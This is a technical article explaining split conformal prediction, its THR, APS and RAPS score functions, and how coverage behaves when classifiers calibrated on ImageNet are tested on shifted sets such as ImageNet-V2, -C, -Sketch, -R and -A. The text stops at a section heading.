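# Coverage of conformal prediction sets on shifted versions of ImageNet

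## How conformal prediction sets work and what a shift does to them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and fixes in advance how often the set will contain the right one. If a user of an image classifier asks for 90%, the method gives a list of class labels for each new image, and over many images about nine in ten lists include the true label. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s. It works with any classifier, however accurate, and with data from any distribution, but it assumes that the labelled examples used to set it up come from the same source as the new examples.

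That assumption often fails, because a classifier set up on clean photographs may later receive drawings, blurred frames, or photographs that someone else collected. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, is a common testbed for this problem because researchers have published several altered or re-collected versions of its test images. Researchers usually set up the conformal method on ordinary ImageNet photographs, apply it unchanged to one of the other versions, and count how many prediction sets contain the true label.

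### From softmax outputs to a threshold

An image classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. If these numbers were accurate probabilities, you could build a 90% set by listing the labels from most to least probable and stopping once the total reached 0.9. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tried this naive rule on nine standard ImageNet classifiers. The sets it produced with the Inception network covered 88.5% of images, slightly below the target, and averaged 75 labels.

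Split conformal prediction keeps the softmax outputs and corrects the stopping point. The user sets aside n labelled images that played no part in training (the calibration set) and picks an error rate α, usually 0.1. The user also picks a score function s(x, y), which measures how badly label y fits image x in the light of the classifier's outputs. One minus the softmax output of y will do for now. The rest is mostly sorting, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out:

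1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration images.
2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every label and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores.

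Step 3 keeps the true label of the new image exactly when that label's score is at or below the threshold. Assuming no ties, the 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps. If the 19 scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to fall in any gap. Eighteen of the gaps lie below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration score, so the probability of coverage is 18/20, or 90%. For general n, the probability is k/(n + 1), provided k does not exceed n. This is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

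The pseudocode from Angelopoulos and colleagues selects the k-th *largest* score, but their formula selects the k-th smallest. With 19 scores, following the pseudocode literally would select the second smallest and give 10% coverage. Very small calibration sets have a different problem. With eight images and α = 0.1, k is nine, so no such score exists and the rule has to keep every label. Rounding has no visible effect at ImageNet's scale, since with 25,000 calibration images the excess over 90% is at most 0.00004.

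The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor or learned from a different kind of image. The proof does require the calibration data to match the test data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* with 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. A conformal predictor that worked through the records in time order, refitting its model at each step, covered 85.2% of them against a target of 90%. After a random shuffle of the same records, which makes them exchangeable, it covered 89.9%.

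The 90% is also only an average over all images, which is why statisticians call it marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this weakness with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. Sets that always cover the large group and never cover the small one have exactly 90% marginal coverage. The same example shows the simplest way a shift can lower coverage. If the small group grows to half the population, coverage drops to 50%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the coverage within each group stay the same.

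### Three score functions

The guarantee holds for any score function. Random noise would satisfy it too, with sets that are large and useless. The choice of score therefore decides how big the sets are and which images they miss, and almost every study of shifted ImageNet compares some of the same three. Write p(y) for the softmax output of label y, o(y) for its rank, and ρ(y) for the total softmax output of all labels ranked above it. Then:

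- THR: s(x, y) = 1 − p(y)
- APS: s(x, y) = ρ(y) + u · p(y)
- RAPS: s(x, y) = ρ(y) + u · p(y) + λ · max(0, o(y) − k_reg)

The threshold rule (THR, called LAC or TPS in other papers) keeps every label whose softmax output reaches a fixed cutoff. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved that if the softmax outputs equalled the true probabilities, no other rule with the same coverage would give smaller sets on average.

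Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, argued that a single cutoff gives poor coverage on particular kinds of image because it treats easy images, where one label has nearly all the probability, the same as hard ones, where many labels share it. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds labels from most to least probable until the running total of their probabilities passes a threshold. The u in the formula is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each image. Setting u = 1 gives the plain running total, and Angelopoulos and Bates remark that people usually leave out the randomisation.

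APS can produce large sets when there are 1,000 classes. The softmax outputs far down the list are tiny and noisy, and the order of the labels there is mostly chance. If the true label is deep in that tail for enough of the calibration images, the threshold becomes high enough to include labels that far down. RAPS (regularised APS) adds a penalty λ for each rank beyond k_reg, so a label far down the list is included only if the threshold is much higher. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on ordinary ImageNet images with ResNet-152, a convolutional network, using 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for testing. Both had 90.0% coverage, but the APS sets averaged 10.4 labels and the RAPS sets 2.11.

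Most of that difference comes from a minority of images. For the same network, 552 of 20,000 images received APS sets of more than 100 labels, and none did under a mild penalty (λ = 0.01, starting at the sixth label). But under a heavy penalty (λ = 1), images whose sets held four to six labels had coverage of only 83%, while overall coverage stayed at 90% because easy images had higher coverage.

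An invented example illustrates the three rules. A classifier with four classes outputs 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for marmot, 0.15 for mink and 0.05 for beaver on one image. The example uses u = 1 and, for RAPS, λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2. Kasa and Taylor (2023) used these RAPS values for transformer networks in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*. The thresholds in the table are also invented.

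| Label | Softmax output | THR score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox squirrel | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Marmot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mink | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Beaver | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| **Threshold** | | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **Labels kept** | | squirrel, marmot | squirrel, marmot, mink | squirrel, marmot |

Each score has its own threshold, which comes from applying that score to the calibration images, so the thresholds are not interchangeable. Using the APS threshold of 0.96 with THR would keep every label with a softmax output of at least 0.04, which is all four labels in this example.

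The sets called "APS" can also differ slightly between papers because of implementation details. Angelopoulos and Bates define the APS set to also include the label that brings the running total up to or past the threshold, which prevents empty sets. In the example, the running total after mink is 0.95, below the threshold of 0.96, so their version would add beaver. Kasa and Taylor's formula does not add this extra label.

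Randomisation changes the sets in the other direction. Suppose calibration with random u gave a threshold of 0.90. Mink's score is then 0.80 + 0.15u, which is within the threshold when u is at most two thirds, so the set includes mink two times in three and otherwise stops at marmot. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities, coverage would be 0.55 + 0.25 + ⅔ × 0.15 = 0.90, whereas always including mink would raise it to 0.95. However, a randomised set can be empty. Romano and colleagues give the example of a label with probability 0.6 and a target of 50%, where the ideal randomised rule drops that label one time in six, leaving the set empty.

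THR can return empty sets without any randomness. In the four-class example, a softmax cutoff of 0.20 always admits at least one label, because the top label has at least 0.25. With 1,000 classes, the top label may reach only 0.15, which leaves the set empty. Sadinle and colleagues proposed two repairs. One fills each empty set with the prediction of an ordinary single-label classifier, and the other lowers the cutoffs until no set is empty. A single cutoff for all labels rules out empty sets only if it is at most one divided by the number of classes, which for ImageNet is 0.001 and would let in a great many labels. Because an empty set always counts as a miss, filling it can only raise coverage. It therefore matters whether a study did so, particularly on degraded images, where the softmax outputs may flatten out.

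### What changes when the images change

Now let the calibration images come from a distribution P and the new images from a different distribution Q, and leave the threshold q where calibration put it. Kasa and Taylor's protocol is typical: they calibrated on half of the ImageNet validation images and used that same threshold on the other half and on every shifted test set. The method raises no error when this happens. It goes on producing sets, and step 3 still keeps the true label exactly when its score S = s(X, Y) is at or below q. So:

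- coverage before the shift = P(S ≤ q)
- coverage after the shift = Q(S ≤ q)

A shift affects coverage only by changing the share of images for which the true label's score falls on each side of q. The coverage gap is the target coverage minus the coverage measured after the shift.

If THR uses a softmax cutoff of 0.20, and the true label scores above 0.8 on 60% of the old images, between 0.2 and 0.8 on 30%, and below 0.2 on 10%, coverage is 90%. If a shift changes these shares to 30%, 60% and 10%, the classifier is much less sure of the right answer, but coverage stays at 90% because the true label still scores below the cutoff on only 10% of images. A shift to 45%, 25% and 30% reduces the share above 0.8 by less but lowers coverage to 70%.

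This gives a simple limit on the loss. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. "The true label's score is at or below q" is one event among many, so the loss P(S ≤ q) − Q(S ≤ q) cannot exceed the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of true-label scores. The argument works for every value of q, and averaging over calibration sets then gives

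coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − TV(old true-label scores, new true-label scores).

If the distribution of scores within each band stays the same, the distance in the 45/25/30 example is 0.20, and the coverage loss is also 0.20. In the 30/60/10 example, the distance is 0.30 but the coverage loss is zero. The bound is therefore a worst case and can be very loose.

Barber and colleagues proved a more general result that allows each data point to have its own distribution and the points to depend on one another. For independent data, their theorem leads to a bound with a factor of two in front of the distance. The version without that factor follows from their remark about data that are close to exchangeable. The argument compares the real sequence of scores with an imaginary one in which the test score also comes from P. The imaginary sequence is exchangeable, so it has the full coverage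 guarantee. The two sequences differ only in the test score, so their coverage can differ by at most the distance between that score's two distributions.

They also stress that the bound should use scores rather than raw data, which is crucial for images. Photographs and pencil sketches differ so much in their pixels that the distance between the two image distributions would be close to 1, and the bound would allow coverage of zero. The scores of their true labels may still overlap substantially. Because the distance depends on the score function, the same shift can lower coverage more for some score functions than for others. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated for 90% coverage on ImageNet and measured 64% for APS on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images, against 38% for both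 THR and RAPS. The bound then implies that the distance between the score distributions on the two datasets was at least about 0.26 for APS and at least about 0.52 for THR and RAPS.

Barber and colleagues introduced their bound partly to justify giving less weight to calibration points that are less similar to the test point. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a textbook form of the same theorem and suggests, for instance, giving more weight to recently gathered data. Such weighting helps when some of the calibration data are closer to the target than the rest, but it does little here because every ordinary ImageNet photograph comes from the same source and is, for this purpose, equally far from a sketch. Lowering all the weights together only makes the sets larger, until in the extreme case they contain every label.

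Computing the bound requires labelled images, because it depends on the scores of the *true* labels. A classifier gives a score for every label on a new image, but those scores don't establish which label is true. Suppose a thousand new images all produce the softmax outputs of the four-class example, and THR returns {squirrel, marmot} each time. Coverage is 100% if they are all squirrels and zero if they are all minks, yet the images and outputs could be the same in both cases. Yilmaz and Heckel accordingly describe calibration from unlabelled data as impossible in general. Barber and colleagues similarly say that no method can guarantee coverage for a test point from a wholly unfamiliar distribution without further assumptions.

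One such assumption is that the new images differ only in how often each kind of image appears, while the relationship between image and label stays the same. Even then, the user must know or accurately estimate how much the frequency of each kind has changed, which is hard in a space as large as that of photographs. Someone with labels for the new images hardly needs the bound, because they can measure coverage directly by counting how often the prediction sets contain the true label, and can use the same labels to recalibrate. The bound helps explain why coverage falls but is nearly useless for predicting how much. It doesn't even show whether coverage will fall or rise, since under some shifts the true labels' scores are lower than before and coverage rises above the target.

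### Accuracy, coverage and set size

The performance of prediction sets under shift has at least three measures, which can change separately. Accuracy is the share of images whose top-ranked label is correct. Coverage is the share whose set contains the correct label. Set size, which some papers call inefficiency, is the average number of labels in a set.

If the animal in the four-class example is a marmot, the classifier's top answer is wrong, but all three sets contain the true label. A test set made up entirely of such images would give 0% accuracy and 100% coverage. With THR and 1,000 classes, an image can instead count towards accuracy but not coverage, if the top label is correct but its softmax output, say 0.15, is below the cutoff. A shift can also lower coverage without changing accuracy, for instance by moving the true label from second place to fiftieth on images that the classifier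 already got wrong.

When Angelopoulos and colleagues moved ResNet-152 from ordinary ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. RAPS coverage stayed at 90.0% because the researchers had recalibrated on 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2, but the average set size rose from 2.11 to 5.69 labels. With a fixed threshold, coverage can fall and sets can grow at the same time.

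A more accurate model does not always produce smaller prediction sets. Kasa and Taylor compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the usual way and one trained to produce small prediction sets. On ordinary ImageNet, with a coverage target of 99%, both reached 99% coverage. The version trained in the usual way was more accurate (76.9% against 72.4%), but its sets were larger, averaging 32.2 labels against 29.9.

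*Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data) and found that more accurate models tended to give smaller sets with all three scores, THR, APS and RAPS. It also measured how evenly coverage was spread over classes by averaging the absolute difference between each class's coverage and the target. With APS, this average barely changed with model accuracy. With RAPS it improved as accuracy rose, and with THR it got worse as the datasets became harder. The paper calls this measure "CovGap", but "average class deviation" is a less confusing name because the measure can be large when the marginal coverage gap is zero.

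Set size is useful in practice because a user can monitor it without labels. Sets that grow on new data suggest that the classifier is less certain, but the growth may fall well short of what is needed to maintain coverage. A classifier that puts 0.99 on a wrong label will produce a set containing only that label, so a test set full of confident mistakes would have small sets and very low coverage.

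### How much of a drop is noise

Measured coverage is a proportion, so on N test images with underlying coverage c, its standard error is √(c(1 − c)/N). ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, which at 90% coverage gives a standard error of √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003. About 95% of test sets of that size would give a measured coverage within 0.006 of the underlying value. The standard error is largest at 50% coverage, where it is 0.005 for 10,000 images and about 0.006 for the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A.

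The calibration set adds a second source of noise, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) emphasizes. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold that is slightly too high or too low, so coverage varies around the target even with unlimited test images. Without a shift, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set with low coverage. The spread is wider for smaller calibration sets, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also derives. With 1,000 calibration images, coverage is typically between 0.88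 and 0.92, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. With 25,000, half of the ImageNet validation set, the standard deviation is only about 0.002.

Angelopoulos and Bates also give a formula that combines the two sources of variation. For one run with 25,000 calibration images, 10,000 test images and no shift, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.0035. A measured coverage of 0.897 is therefore within ordinary sampling variation, 0.89 is nearly three standard deviations low and probably reflects a real shortfall, and 0.85 is far too low for sampling to explain. After a shift, the Beta distribution no longer applies exactly. The threshold still varies by the same small amount, but the effect on coverage depends on how many true-label scores in the shifted data lie close to it.

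Kasa and Taylor averaged their results over ten random choices of the calibration half, which smooths out much of the noise from calibration. But all ten runs used the same shifted test images, so the average still includes the 0.003 of noise from a test set of 10,000.

Comparisons between two score functions on the same images are more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because the same images are hard for both. The precision depends on how often exactly one of the two sets contains the true label. If this happens on 4% of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in coverage is about √(0.04/10,000), or 0.002. Coverage estimates for single classes are far noisier. ImageNet-V2 has ten images per class on average, and at 90% coverage the standard error on ten images is about 0.095.

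## How the shifted ImageNet test sets were made, 2019 to 2021

Coverage studies on shifted ImageNet rely mostly on five test sets. They were built to measure accuracy, and some of their design choices affect coverage for reasons largely unrelated to how well a classifier handles new images. All five reuse ImageNet's classes, so an ImageNet classifier can run on them without retraining. ImageNet's ordinary validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes.

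| Test set | Images | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Nothing on purpose: a repeat of the collection process |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 in each of 75 versions | 1,000 | Image quality, by algorithm |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Style: black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Style: paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Selection: only photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong |

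ImageNet-A appeared as a preprint in 2019 and ImageNet-R in 2020. Both then appeared at conferences in 2021, so later papers date them to that year.

### A second collection of photographs

ImageNet's creators gathered candidate photographs from sources such as Flickr, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to select those that showed a given class. By 2019 researchers had spent years tuning classifiers against the same validation images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process to find out how much of the progress would hold on new images. They took Flickr images from a similar period and showed workers grids of 48 images for one class at a time, with at least ten workers per image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its class. The grids also included original validation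 images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for those too.

The team then drew ten images per class in three ways. MatchedFrequency imitates the spread of selection frequencies among the original images of each class. Threshold0.7 samples from images that at least 70% of workers selected, and TopImages takes the ten that workers selected most often. The size and direction of the change in accuracy depended on this choice. Compared with the original validation set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on MatchedFrequency and 3.2 points on Threshold0.7, and rose by 2.1 points on TopImages.

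"ImageNet-V2" normally means MatchedFrequency, and the coverage studies appear to follow that convention. ResNet-152 scores 67.0% on MatchedFrequency. Angelopoulos and colleagues reported the same figure, and Kasa and Taylor measured 66.95%.

The drops in accuracy were a surprise in 2019. The top-1 accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of the best model in the comparison fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's top-5 accuracy, the share of images with the true label among its five highest-ranked answers, fell from 96% to 90%. Top-5 accuracy is the coverage of a prediction set that always holds five labels, so the coverage of these uncalibrated sets fell by six points.

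### Corrupted copies

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was made by applying 15 algorithms to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. The algorithms imitate sensor noise, several kinds of blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Where possible, the effect varies between images, so the fog differs from one image to the next. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage.

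Hendrycks and Dietterich reported the original results relative to AlexNet. For each of the 15 corruptions, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, then averaged the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning that its error was on average 76.7% of AlexNet's. On clean images its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so ResNet-50 lost much of its relative advantage under corruption. Kasa and Taylor later gave plain accuracies for ResNet-50: 76.1% on clean images, 65.0% averaged over the five brightness severities and 32.9% for Gaussian noise.

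With a range that wide, an "ImageNet-C average" depends heavily on which corruptions it includes. Kasa and Taylor used four, one from each of the benchmark's main categories. Yilmaz and Heckel used 18, so they must have included some of the extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied alongside the standard 15.

Every image in ImageNet-C is a corrupted copy of a clean image and keeps the same label. A researcher can therefore count the images whose prediction sets lose the true label after corruption and those whose sets gain it. For example, coverage falls from 90% to 80% if 12% of the sets lose the label and 2% gain it. With 25,000 pairs, the standard error of that drop is about 0.0023, compared with 0.0032 for two separate samples of 25,000 images each. The clean and corrupted images have the same class frequencies and labelling mistakes, so neither can explain a difference in coverage.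 However, an image keeps its label even when corruption hides the object, so some misses at severity 5 may be images that nobody could identify.

Calibration usually uses half of the validation images, and corrupted copies of that half are not really new images. Kasa and Taylor list 50,000 images for ImageNet-C, so they seem to have tested on those copies as well. The effect should be tiny, because only one threshold is fitted to 25,000 scores. Still, clean and corrupted results are directly comparable only on the half that calibration did not use.

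### Sketches and renditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name, restricted to black and white. They aimed for 100 results per class, deleted irrelevant ones by hand and settled on 50 per class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. The set therefore has fewer than 50,000 independent images, so the usual standard errors are slightly too small, particularly for single classes with many copies.

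Wang and colleagues collected the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch independently of the ImageNet validation images, although Yilmaz and Heckel at one point describe them as sketches of those images. Because no sketch corresponds to a particular validation image, the two sets cannot be compared image by image, as ImageNet-C and the validation set can. AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches was 12.0% top-1 and 24.8% top-5.

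ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), covers more styles. The team searched mainly on Flickr for cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys and video-game images of ImageNet objects, whereas ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs. Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked the labels and removed images that showed more than one class. The team kept to 200 classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are harder to find than renditions of others, such as strawberries, and partly because annotators could not be expected to distinguish Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers in cartoons.

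They also added line drawings from an earlier dataset, after removing mirrored duplicates. That dataset is almost certainly ImageNet-Sketch, because it contains flipped copies. If so, the two test sets overlap, and similar results on both are weaker evidence than similar results on two independent sets would be.

ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 92.1% of ordinary images from the same 200 classes. Using its 76.1% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the baseline would understate the drop by 16 points.

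### Photographs that defeat a ResNet-50

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected to be difficult for ResNet-50. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded many images for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. A second filter limited how often any one confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx, could appear. Finally, people chose clear images that showed only one of the classes. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the second filter, and 80 in the final set.

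The team estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, got about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal images of these classes. ResNet-50 is a special case because the filter kept only images that it misclassified. Kasa and Taylor measured its accuracy at 0.03%, or about two images in 7,500, which suggests that they used the same weights as the filter or very similar ones. ResNet-152 got 5.95% and a vision transformer, ViT-B, got 43.05%. Any ranking of models on ImageNet-A therefore puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage that the other models don't fully share.

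The filter affects THR, which uses a softmax cutoff, more directly than APS. One of the two filtering networks was a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 restricted to 200 of its outputs. On every image that passed the filter, this network assigned the true class a probability of at most 15%. Including the other 800 outputs can only lower that probability. If calibration sets the THR cutoff above 0.15, the network's coverage on ImageNet-A is therefore zero, apart from differences in cropping. If the cutoff is lower, THR can cover only images whose true class has a probability between the cutoff and 0.15. The filter affects APS less because it does not limit how many of the top-ranked classes an APS set can include. The ResNet-50 coverage reported by Kasa and Taylor is consistent with this, at 2.9% with THR and 20.3% with APS.

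Coverage on ImageNet-A also doesn't estimate coverage on any collection of photographs a user is likely to encounter. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded about 89% of the dragonfly pictures because at least one of the networks did reasonably well on them. They say they wanted the hardest images and left out those of moderate difficulty. ImageNet-A is useful for testing whether prediction sets grow when the classifier is badly wrong, but much less useful for predicting a failure rate.

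### Three ways to score 200 classes

An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 softmax outputs, but ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. Researchers have to decide how to handle the other 800 outputs, both at calibration and at test time.

Yilmaz and Heckel kept all 1,000 classes throughout to test their recalibration method under adverse conditions, including the class imbalance that a user might meet in practice. Sharma and Dutta (2026) removed the 800 classes at both stages in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, a study of models that match images to text descriptions of the classes.

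Kasa and Taylor used their single 1,000-class threshold here too, but they don't say how they scored ImageNet-R. They probably tested on 200 labels, because their accuracies of 36.16% for ResNet-50 and 41.33% for ResNet-152 match the ImageNet-R paper's own 200-label results, which are 36.1% and 41.3% when converted from error rates. A match on two networks is unlikely to be luck. The set sizes also suggest 200 labels, since ResNet-50's APS sets averaged 27 labels on ImageNet-R and 118 on motion-blurred images, even though its accuracy was about the same on both.

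| Study | Labels at calibration | Labels at test |
|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and Heckel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kasa and Taylor (inferred) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sharma and Dutta | 200 | 200 |

Researchers can remove labels at test time in two ways. They can build the sets as usual and then delete the labels that ImageNet-R doesn't contain. This shrinks the sets but leaves coverage unchanged, because the true label is never deleted. More commonly, they first drop the 800 outputs for those labels and rescale the remaining 200 to add up to 1. Each remaining output then rises or stays the same, so coverage can't fall if the THR cutoff is unchanged.

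Rescaling can add a label to an APS set or remove one. In the earlier four-class example (fox squirrel 0.55, marmot 0.25, mink 0.15, beaver 0.05), if only squirrel and mink belong to the smaller label space, rescaling gives them 0.79 and 0.21. Mink's probability was below the THR cutoff of 0.20 and is now above it. But its APS score, the running total, rises from 0.95 to 1.00, which is over the APS threshold of 0.96. If the animal is a mink, the THR set now includes the true label and the APS set no longer does. The example is extreme because only two labels remain, but the same thing can happen with 200.

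Restricting the labels at calibration raises the THR cutoff. Choosing among 200 well-separated classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so true labels receive higher softmax outputs. ResNet-50, for example, has 92.1% accuracy on ordinary images of the 200 classes, which is already above the 90% target, so THR can only come down to 90% coverage by rejecting some correct top predictions. Those images get empty sets even before any shift. A cutoff that strict will also admit fewer true labels on renditions than one calibrated on 1,000 classes.

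The mixed protocol has the opposite problem. A threshold set for 1,000 classes probably covers more than 90% of ordinary images when only 200 labels compete, so measuring the gap from 90% understates the drop in coverage. If coverage were 97% on ordinary images of the 200 classes and 50% on renditions, the change of style would have lowered coverage by 47 points, but the reported gap would be 40. Keeping 1,000 labels throughout doesn't fully solve this, since a predictor with 90% coverage over all classes may have more or less on these 200. A simple fix is to use coverage on ordinary validation images of the same 200 classes as the baseline, with the same threshold and label space. Calibrating and testing on the same 200 classes makes 90% the expected coverage on ordinary images, so this protocol is the best of the three for isolating the effect of style. However, it leaves about 5,000 calibration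 images instead of 25,000, which raises the standard deviation in coverage from about 0.002 to 0.004.

Set sizes are harder to compare across protocols, because 20 labels are 2% of the possible answers when there are 1,000 classes and 10% when there are 200. Sharma and Dutta warn that their 200-class set sizes are not directly comparable with 1,000-class results, including their own on ImageNet-Sketch. All of this also applies to ImageNet-A.

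### Whether ImageNet-V2 is a real shift

The accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 was puzzling because the new images looked, if anything, slightly easier. Workers selected them 73% of the time on average, against 71% for the originals. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was chance, but with 10,000 images it could account for only about one point either way, far less than the drop. The second was overfitting to the old validation images. This should have produced diminishing returns for newer models, but each point gained on the old set came with 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. They acknowledged that this test would not detect overfitting that affected every model equally. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two collections, which they suspected came from small variations in how people had judged the images.

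*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a more specific cause: the matching step had made the new images harder. Ten judgements give only a rough estimate of how readily people accept an image. The paper compares this to flipping many coins ten times each, where a few fair coins will show ten heads and look the same as coins that always land heads. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed one round of selection, while the Flickr candidates were mostly unscreened. So when one image from each group scored 0.75, people would probably accept the ImageNet image more often than its score suggested and the candidate less often.

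Their new measurements support this. With 40 new judgements per image, selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, whereas the replacements had scored higher in the earlier measurements. Because they had changed how they screened and paid workers, they also went back to the earlier judgements. When they matched images on five of these judgements instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, the accuracy gap widened from 12 points to 14.

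They then reweighted ImageNet-V2 so that its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Simple reweighting with the 40 judgements reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a fitted statistical model to 3.6, give or take 1.5. People quote the last figure, which depends most on modelling assumptions, but even simple reweighting halves the gap. The remainder could come from a genuine change in the photographs, overfitting, or biases the model leaves out, such as some workers accepting nearly everything.

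The two sets are still not exchangeable. If ImageNet-V2 has more images that people find doubtful, that is a shift, and a threshold from the ordinary validation set has no coverage guarantee on it. On the first account, a coverage gap is roughly what to expect when someone else collects photographs by the same method. On the second, much of the gap comes from matching on noisy scores, and a more faithful replication would lose less coverage. If the coverage gap shrank in the same proportion as the accuracy gap, a ten-point gap would become about three points, but there is no reason to expect exactly that proportion, because accuracy and coverage can change separately. The reweighting would work just as well for coverage, with "the set contains the true label" in place of "the top label is correct". Kasa and Taylor acknowledge the doubt in a footnote and treat ImageNet-V2 as a small but real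 shift, which seems fair.

If a classifier has overfit to the validation images, it may give their true labels unusually high scores. Calibrating on half of those images would then produce a threshold too strict for new photographs, even ones from the same source. Testing on the other half would not reveal the problem, because the scores there would be inflated too.

### One recorded label per image

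ImageNet gives each image one label, but many images could have several. The workers who selected images for ImageNet-V2, like those for the original, were told to accept an image of the target class regardless of other objects in the scene. For example, a photograph labeled "computer keyboard" may also show a mouse on a desk. A prediction set containing only "mouse" and "desk" would count as a miss for that photograph, even though both labels are correct.

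Calibration compensates for images with several plausible labels as long as they are equally common before and after the shift, because it loosens the threshold until the prediction sets contain 90% of the recorded labels. Suppose coverage is 95% on images with one plausible label and 70% on images with several, and that images with several make up 20% of the calibration data. Overall coverage is then 90%. If their share doubles to 40% in the test set, coverage falls to 85%.

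Disagreement about labels may explain part of the coverage lost on ImageNet-V2. Engstrom and colleagues say that an image with a low selection frequency is probably confusing or mislabeled, and they found that such images are more common in the new set. Checking the prediction sets against every valid label would help show how much of the loss this explains, but the calibration images would need the same treatment. If the threshold were calibrated on single labels and tested against several, coverage would be inflated, because a prediction set could count as correct by containing any one of the valid labels.

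Images with more than one valid label are less likely to explain the coverage losses on the other test sets. In ImageNet-C, the ambiguous images are the same before and after corruption. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, graduate students removed images that fitted more than one class. That screening should, if anything, raise coverage measured against a single label, so multiple valid labels do not explain the losses on those two sets.

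## First coverage measurements, 2020 to 2022

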